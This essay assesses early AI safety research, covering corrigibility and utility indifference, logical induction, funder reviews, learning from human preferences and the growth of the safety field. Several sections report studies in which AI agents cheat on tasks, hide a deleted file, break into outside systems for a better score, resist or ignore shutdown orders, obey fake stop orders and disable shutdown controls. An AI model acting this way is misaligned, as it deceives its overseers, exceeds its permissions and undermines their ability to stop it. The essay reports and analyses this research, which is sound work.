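The first result is a definition with a partial solution. The 2015 version of *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, calls for an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off, does not deceive them, repairs its safety measures if they break, and builds the same properties into any AI it creates.

To see why this is hard, suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10, and its designers choose how much it values shutting down after someone presses a button.

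| Value of shutting down when pressed | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Stop people from pressing the button |
| 15 | Get someone to press the button |
| 5, plus compensation of 5 | Neither |

The last row is Armstrong's idea, called utility indifference. The designers add a correction to the agent's goals:

Compensation = expected value if nobody presses − expected value if someone presses

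The agent then expects the same value either way. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep it working. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's expected value by 0.1, the agent leaves it broken. Soares and his co-authors pointed out this kind of failure themselves, and concluded that none of their proposals met all the requirements.

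Eleven years later, philosophers still work from the original definition, mostly by weakening its requirements. They have not settled exactly what to require. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a narrower version by Elliott Thornley, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses the button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper then drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

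The second result, logical induction, is a piece of mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance, but the standard theory gives the correct digit 100% and the rest nothing. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI found an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities in such cases. It works roughly like a betting market:

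1. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. The algorithm sets a price for every share each day, and the price serves as the probability.
3. It considers more and more trading strategies that a computer could carry out efficiently.
4. It sets prices so that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

Many desirable properties follow from the last condition. For example, the prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before anyone proves them. However, the guarantees give little indication of how soon this happens, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

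By MIRI's own standard, logical induction was a great success. In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The next year, in a public question session, he counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three (MIRI 2016). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it important and theoretically interesting. But companies have trained their systems to do mathematics without it, and ten years later they do not use it to make those systems safe.

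### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and Daniel Dewey, who managed the funder's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself. Overall, the results were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

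Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

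The review had weaknesses. All four advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a rival programme, and two of them had argued against Yudkowsky's approach in 2013. The selection favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. No outside academic reviewed logical induction, one of the five results, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may be true, but the prediction doesn't help establish whether MIRI had made progress.

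Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a further grant of $3.75 million over three years, which followed a machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, while seeing much the same advantages and drawbacks as before. Together with the earlier grant, these total $6.9 million.

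Dewey's 2017 assessment helps explain why a sceptic would fund this research. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, if it matured and there was little other safety research. He cut this to 10% because he thought other approaches would probably make it unnecessary, especially training AIs to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. That was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, since hardly anyone else would fund it.

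His best argument against the theory was that he could find no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of an ideal AI to fix a fault in a real one, though researchers had known about one such description, AIXI, for well over a decade. Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect each theorem to fix a particular fault. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. The example shows that a small early choice can do lasting harm, but better theory would have helped only if it had reached the people designing C, and the people who designed today's AI systems were not following MIRI's theory.

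Dewey also noticed that other parts of MIRI's agenda had done better. Researchers in Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify an AI's values. MIRI had instead put most of its effort into designing reliable agents, which *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes as the challenge with the most questions that people could work on at the time. It is sensible to choose problems by tractability when nobody knows AGI's design, but here it drew effort towards the part of the agenda that depended most on that design.

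### MIRI's own judgement

MIRI changed direction several times. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a new programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. People sometimes read this as a verdict on MIRI's earlier theoretical research, which had continued on a smaller scale.

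In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The organisation wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and it had become more pessimistic that research would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. In a poll the previous autumn, the median MIRI researcher had expected AGI in nine years. One staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

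So MIRI didn't decide that it had been wrong to want a theory. It decided that it wouldn't have one in time.

### Cheating for a higher score

The early theorists proved that some idealised agents would seize control of their own reward. "Concrete Problems" described a more ordinary version, reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in how it is scored. Researchers can now count how often systems do this.

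In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

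| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. For example, the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is still small compared with the gap between the best and worst models.

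Models also cheat on tests designed to measure something else. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. When a setup mistake made one test impossible, the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited each of the 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and removing them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

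The theorists correctly predicted that this would happen, but were less accurate about why. Their proofs concern agents that plan to maximise a reward, whereas a language model in use usually receives no reward and may just be repeating habits that earned high scores in training. Early writers also expected the problem to get worse as AIs became capable of tampering. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training makes much of the difference, though it warns that more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways.

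Some people drew the wrong lesson from the prediction. Open Philanthropy's early review of the field suggested that an AI with a bad goal might just set its own reward to the maximum, which could make it less of a threat to the world. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, to get a better score.

The early theory mostly modelled one agent at a time, so it explained little about how cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those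 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Early warnings about cheating by AI models gave researchers a name for the problem, and Gray Swan and Vaid both use it. But the improvements seem to have come from ordinary trial and error, and they did not require a theory of ideal agents. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The strictest instructions that Kouremetis tried cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models showed signs of cheating more when told not to.

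### Resisting shutdown

An AI might resist shutdown, the argument goes, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cite the 2015 corrigibility paper as part of the theory behind their test. They took records of AI agents at work, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what a model did next. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its real operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks in each of three settings, with six kinds of order at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

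The models failed to comply in about 1.9% of them. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, on one set of tasks. Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on. The reasons they gave partly match the theory. In the setting with real programmers' sessions, 25.8% of the noncompliant answers put the task first and another 8.0% mentioned that it was nearly finished. But in the setting where models resisted most, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious, at 38.6%.

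Doubt about who sent the order strongly affects how models respond. In an earlier set of tests without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero. Models that obeyed readily also tended to obey fake orders. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop order in a file, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. In the 2015 model, the agent always knows whether someone has pressed the button, but real agents don't always know. The signature check, a standard tool from computer security, did more for most of these models than any result in decision theory has.

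A model may also disobey because its instructions are unclear. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note that ambiguous instructions explain much of the dramatic sabotage in some earlier shutdown tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. In one of the two studies it covers, the scenarios left a model no harmless way to achieve its goal, so the model may only have been trying to achieve that goal.

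Wiedermann-Möller and his co-authors tried to avoid these faults. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a forbidden shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. When the approved method could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

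This is the best support for the theory in any of these studies, because the theory predicts that agents will do such things when doing so helps them reach their goal. But the support is modest, since not every shortcut involved shutdown, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to know why a model took a shortcut.

At least one attempt to solve the shutdown problem descends from the early work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that it gains nothing by blocking an update, which was also the aim of Armstrong's compensation. In a test with three language models, the modified goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown over reward hacking. However, the experimenters stated the goal in the models' prompts, and an AI may follow a goal it reads in a prompt without having it in any deeper sense. The result is promising, but companies do not yet depend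 on the method.

### Learning from human preferences

The clearest success of early safety research came from the people who wanted to study learning systems. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and four co-authors, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train an AI on a task that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a score. Their method repeats these steps:

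1. The AI tries things out in a game or simulation.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip people will choose.
4. The AI practises to earn a high score from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. Then

Chance that a person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

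If the two scores are 3 and 1, the predicted chance is 88%. When people choose differently from the prediction, the training adjusts the scores.

The researchers tested training from people's preferences with simulated robots and Atari video games. They used about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the AI did. Others had already trained simple agents from preferences, but this work made the method practical for deep learning.

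OpenAI then moved the method from games to language, having people compare written answers instead of clips. In early 2022 it published InstructGPT, a language model trained this way to follow instructions. Evaluators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used nearly the same method, and its competitors adopted similar ones.

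A safety method that researchers developed on video games in 2017 became part of the first widely used chatbots five years later, although nobody knew at the time that chatbots would be the leading systems. Ord's guess that early research keeps less than a tenth of its value looks wrong for this case. Christiano had argued in 2016 that ways of aligning AI need not depend on the details of a network, and the success of his own method is evidence for this. The result also fits Amodei's suggestion in 2013 to anchor an AI's goals with human feedback, and Steinhardt's expectation that year that companies would need a way to specify goals without writing them out. However, it is only one success, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight from everything that people tried.

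Yudkowsky's objection to human feedback has held up too. He had warned that an AI trained on people's approval would learn whatever makes them approve. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Feedback can also encourage shutdown avoidance, a problem that theorists had named. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and others, in which language models with more of this training expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. The study used answers to a questionnaire, and the much lower rates in recent tests suggest that the effect is not inevitable.

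The method also made language models much more useful, which helped start the commercial race that safety researchers now worry about. Its value to safety is smaller to the extent that this race left less time for safety research.

### Three ways to read the record

One reading is that the early theorists were wrong about how AGI would be designed, as the nearsightedness argument predicts. This is largely right about their solutions. Companies didn't build agents that use formal proofs to check their successors, and they don't use logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers said in 2016 that the theoretical work was unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded soon, and so far they have been right.

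The problems that early research described remained relevant when AI designs changed. Reward hacking and resistance to shutdown both appeared in large neural networks, which MIRI's first agenda hardly considered. The change in design reduced the value of the early proofs far more, because they depend on an exact model of the agent.

Others credit the early work with supplying the concepts that later experiments test. Citations in recent papers show that researchers know the theory, but they are weak evidence that researchers needed it. The design of *Instrumental Choices* is stronger evidence. *Instrumental Choices* included a version of each task in which the shortcut was allowed but useless, to test whether usefulness drove the behaviour. Researchers ask that question because somebody first proposed that many different goals would lead an AI to the same few strategies. This reading has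 the most support, though most of the ideas it credits are informal arguments that owe little to the theorems that took up so much of MIRI's time.

MIRI's account is closer to a third reading, in which the theory was on the right track but wasn't finished in time. Good behaviour by current models doesn't refute the theory, because its main claims are about AIs that people can no longer oversee. Some people who work on current systems share part of the worry about such AIs. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

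Ten years without a finished theory is what people would see whether MIRI was making headway on a deep problem or following an unproductive approach. Partial results that helped with real systems would distinguish the two. Logical induction was the best candidate, but nobody has found such a use for it in ten years. That counts against the view that MIRI was making headway, but not decisively, since some mathematics has gone much longer before anyone found a use for it.

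### The missing comparison

Measuring the value of the early research would require comparing this history with one in which nobody did it. People would probably have discovered reward hacking anyway, because it spoils test results and annoys customers, and simple programs had been exploiting their scores for years. If so, the early writing sped up the discovery by a few years at most. Resistance to shutdown, by contrast, is rare and seldom costs a company money, and researchers had to construct special tests to measure it. Without the theory, they might not have thought to run those tests until an agent refused to stop when stopping it mattered.

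Credit is also hard to divide because the rival camps talked to each other so much. Christiano worked with MIRI on mathematical logic before he led the research on human preferences. Amodei and Steinhardt spent hours in 2013 arguing with Yudkowsky about whether feedback could keep an AI's goals close to human ones. If those arguments improved their later work, MIRI deserves some credit for a method it distrusted, but no one can say how much.

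Early work may also have done harm. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy said MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it. Without MIRI, they might have heard about the problem later, but from someone they found easier to take seriously.

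## Whether early work recruited researchers and set a good direction

The early work may have been worthwhile for the people it brought in and the priorities they chose, even if none of its theorems ever helps anyone build a safe AI. Ord and Muehlhauser both made this argument in advance, Ord as a reason to recruit and Muehlhauser partly as a reason to do mathematics. The field has grown since, but it is hard to tell how much of that growth came from what people did between 2013 and 2016, because AI also became far more capable as the field grew.

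### How fast the field grew

Nobody has kept a full count of AI safety researchers, so all figures for the field's size are estimates. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical in 2022. The author's model gave about 50 for 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

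Funding is just as hard to total. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, includes an estimate of roughly $40 million for 2019. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of one team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the team gave more than $150 million in 2025 to recruit and train people, mostly for work on AI.

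| Year | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | About 30 | $1.75 million (2014) |
| 2019–2020 | At least 135, the number invited to a survey of prominent researchers | About $40 million (2019) |
| 2022 | 400 | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | 1,100 | Over $150 million from one team |

The field grew from 30 people to 1,100 in ten years, or by 43% a year. The rate is 35% if only the 600 technical researchers are counted at the end. Spending grew by about 50% a year from 2014 to 2025, even if that team's grants are counted as the whole field's spending. Ord had expected a young movement to grow by over 10% a year. If the field keeps growing by 35% to 43% a year, it will reach a hundred times its 2015 size between about 2028 and 2030.

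That would match Ord's hundred hours of later work for one hour of recruiting only if everyone who joined did so because of earlier members. Cotton-Barratt assumed roughly this in his growth model, though he didn't believe it.

The 2025 analysis fitted a curve to the technical figures and got a lower growth rate, 21% a year. But the curve assumes each organisation always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind's current safety researchers are counted from 2010. This inflates the headcounts for early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

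Ord also expected growth to level off eventually. The total shows no sign of this, having grown by 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth in technical research may be slowing, though, from about 39% a year up to 2022 to 26% a year afterwards, while non-technical work grew fivefold in three years. I would not rely heavily on the difference, since the author keeps revising past figures upwards, and one reader suggested the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher.

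Wei Dai's 2013 example showed that safety work also has to grow faster than work on AGI itself to catch up. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### How people came to the field

Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists FHI, Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works among the strongest influences on several measures, along with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and local and university groups. Most of the influence dates from 2015 to 2018, so these answers are the best available evidence about the period just after the debate.

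By 2023 the picture had changed. In a second survey, 329 people each named the four most important influences on their careers without prompting:

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 4% |
| FHI | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

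MIRI doesn't appear in the published list, which includes influences named by as few as five people. Yudkowsky's essays brought in many more people than MIRI's theorems seem to have. This counts against Muehlhauser's hope that well-posed mathematics would be the better way to attract researchers, at least for people entering the field by 2023.

Both surveys have the same selection bias. Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought promising, and used the answers partly to judge its own grants. Rose says the 2020 data are mostly success stories. Someone who read MIRI's papers in 2014 and decided the whole subject was silly would not be in either sample. There may be such people, since respondents more often felt negatively about organisations and writing linked to the rationalist movement than about others.

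Readers can take years to move from a book into research. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, was given *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, began safety research on the side in 2022, and started Apollo after a training programme in 2023. A seven-year delay between book and research is fine if AGI is 25 to 35 years away, as Ord thought, but harmful if it is 12 years away. Later recruits moved faster. One student went to a retreat in 2022, had three weeks to learn enough to help teach a machine learning course, and was soon an intern at a safety laboratory. He could do this because other people had already set up the retreat, the course and the laboratory.

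### The sceptics of 2013

All three people who challenged MIRI's strategy in October 2013 went on to work on AI safety or to fund it.

Amodei described how he came to AI safety research in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He had known the safety community's work for a while, but its abstract talk of utility functions and incentives gave him nothing to act on. Meanwhile, he was working on speech recognition and helping to lead a project called Deep Speech 2. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech was excellent with Americans but terrible with British or Indian speakers, and it gave no warning when it failed. He thought researchers could look for general principles behind such failures instead of patching them one at a time.

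"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, joined OpenAI that summer, and a year later its safety team still consisted of him and Paul Christiano. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then left to co-found Anthropic, which he now runs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the two founders recall that most of the company's early employees had worked together before, on projects including GPT-3 and "Concrete Problems."

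Steinhardt had wanted a similar framing earlier. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, he told Muehlhauser that MIRI's trouble with other researchers was perhaps more cultural than intellectual. He said he would start by pointing to badly engineered systems and the world's growing reliance on them. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar piece, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited by it. Two and a half years later, Steinhardt co-authored "Concrete Problems".

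Karnofsky, who had called the 2013 meeting, directed more than $100 million to AI safety and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*.

Amodei told Wiblin that he moved from biophysics into AI because AI had begun to work, so it would be a stretch to say that MIRI recruited him. But the early writers gave him a subject and an approach to it that he wanted to improve on. I find this a more persuasive case for early work than the surveys, because the people whom early work influenced most were arguing against it.

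### What the 2015 conference changed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and FLI awarded its first research grants later that year.

The grants clearly changed who did the work, bringing universities into a field of two institutes in about eighteen months. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that universities spent nothing on technical AI safety in 2014 or 2015 and $1.22 million in 2016, nearly a fifth of that year's total, with most of the money coming from FLI. The 2016 figure is partly an assumption, since nobody knew how fast the grantees were spending.

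*A Genealogy of AI Safety* goes further and credits the conference with bringing in Open Philanthropy, the field's first big donor. That seems too generous. The conference may have made up Karnofsky's mind, but he had already been arguing with MIRI about strategy for well over a year by then.

The conference and what followed are also relevant to an old disagreement about how much work a problem needs before other researchers can take it up. In the summary of the October 2013 meeting that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei say that a plain English description is enough to get academics working on a problem. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone. "Concrete Problems" was largely a plain English description, and plenty of people took it up. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that they worked on the easier problems and not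 on the ones that concerned him.

In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one of its co-founders remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for that paper. The co-founder says that the list of problems hasn't held up that well, but that the paper mattered as "a consensus-building exercise". People tend to be kind to their own papers, so the admission about the list is stronger evidence than the praise. The consensus-building role is also very close to Ord's exception for early research that gives a subject academic credibility.

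Ord's example of a good early bet is AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing "Broad Timelines", Dafoe was trying to found a field with that name and Ord didn't understand what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In early 2017 it consisted of small groups, including one at Yale on the global politics of AI, whose members worked mostly for little or no pay. Governance research didn't require guessing AGI's design, which made it a good choice before the design was known. But this is a single example, and Ord chose it knowing that the field had flourished.

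### Whether it was too soon to build a field

Hanson thought in 2019 that it was still too early to build a field. But he told AI Impacts that starting was crazy only if the wait for AGI was ten times as long as it takes to build the field. He expected a very long wait because innovation mostly comes in many small steps. He thought that if researchers had needed seventy years to get halfway, they were unlikely to cover the other half in five. He also saw the boom of the 2010s as much like earlier booms, with impressive demonstrations and a long way still to go.

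The early field builders pass his test. They took about ten years to grow the field from a few dozen people to a thousand. If AGI arrives in 2050, the median in the slower of the two expert forecasts from 2026, they started 35 years ahead, three and a half times as long as that growth took. If it arrives in 2027, they started 12 years ahead, which was barely enough time.

Hanson still has a point about how easily latecomers can catch up. At 43% annual growth, a field that started four years later would have had about 260 people in 2025 instead of 1,100, but that assumes it would have grown at the same rate. If ChatGPT would have drawn people to safety work anyway, the later field could have closed the gap quickly, except that it would have lacked experienced people to teach them. Training programmes now turn away most applicants, and the field has too few senior researchers to supervise those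 who are accepted, because training senior researchers takes longer than three weeks.

### Whether the first agenda stuck

Another worry is that the first people in a field set its agenda for everyone who follows. In 2014 there were only two programmes to build on, FHI's broad strategic thinking and MIRI's mathematics. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

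The early agenda did not last. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, foundations and strategy make up 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. The first figure represents only six of nine events, and the compiler collected recent events more thoroughly, but the drop is too large for these limitations to explain. Some of the directions that replaced foundations and strategy were largely unplanned. Papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while the dataset records only about $1 million of grants for it. Much of the work happened inside AI companies.

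Early choices had a longer effect on where recruits came from. In the 2020 survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the influence that respondents credited to all local and university groups. Early choices also delayed work on governance. Budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20% in 2016, when the field's total spending doubled, and in 2022 the field still had three technical researchers for every person in non-technical work. If governments turn out to matter as much as MIRI now believes, that imbalance was a serious mistake, and setting a different direction in 2014 could have corrected it more easily.

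### Recruits in the AI race

The most serious charge is that early work supplied talented people and money to the companies racing to build AGI. Amodei is the obvious example. In 2017, Open Philanthropy also granted OpenAI $30 million, more than two-thirds of what it spent on technical safety that year. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes one person whose career began with a free copy of Ord's book *The Precipice* and led to a job at OpenAI.

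In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that his safety work might speed up AI a little, but that this was "probably a minor effect". That estimate now looks too low, because training from human preferences went on to make chatbots useful. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), from the same month, he says that the most valuable safety research also helps solve present-day problems. Research like that is easy to recruit for, but it also improves products, so his approach carried an inherent risk of speeding up AI.

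A growing field loses a larger share of its research when AGI comes early than a field of constant size does. If safety research grows by 40% a year until AGI arrives, losing the last year removes 29% of all the research that people would have done before AGI. Recruits who brought AGI forward by a year would therefore have to make the whole field 40% more productive to break even. In a field of constant size with ten years to go, they would have to make it 11% more productive.

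The recruits' defenders usually reply that other companies would have built the same models just as soon. This is plausible for any one employee, but much less so for a group that helped build GPT-3 and then founded a leading company. A better reply is that insiders can slow a company down. Some have begun to, though Anthropic's six-week delay has gained very little time so far. Whether the recruits can be defended depends mostly on what they do next.

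### Early work or the success of AI

*Building the field of AI safety* argues that field building works, and contrasts the field today with the field before 2017. AI also improved greatly over those years, so the contrast can't show whether field building or AI progress caused the field to grow. The timing of the growth is slightly more informative.

The growth in safety papers looks like a response to AI's success. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 351 safety papers in 2021 and 427 in 2022, a rise of 22%. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the number roughly doubled every year, to 3,813 in 2025. That is an elevenfold rise since 2021. It would have been fourfold if safety papers had grown at the same rate as machine learning papers in general, which double about every two years.

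Grants for governance, by contrast, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022, and then to $18.4 million in 2023. The 26-fold rise to 2022 came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, although the dataset's compiler describes the growth as an explosion after ChatGPT. Early funders had begun to build the field before most politicians had any reason to care about it. They may have been reacting to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so even this evidence is ambiguous.

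Early safety work and improving language models often worked together to bring people into the field. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and its evaluations group, now METR, began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022. When governments started setting up safety institutes in 2023, some people already knew how to run such tests. A student at Harvard became convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved, but he was already in a reading group where he could do something about it. There may be no good way to divide the credit for his career between the reading group and the models.

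Better data could still reduce the uncertainty. Harvard and Stanford had influential student groups early, while Rose suggests that Princeton and MIT had room for much more. If the groups mattered, more Harvard and Stanford graduates should have entered the field than similarly trained graduates of Princeton and MIT, and the gap should have appeared before ChatGPT. Training programmes could also track the applicants they narrowly rejected. If most of them are doing safety research five years later, the programmes, and the early work that led to them, deserve less credit than they get.
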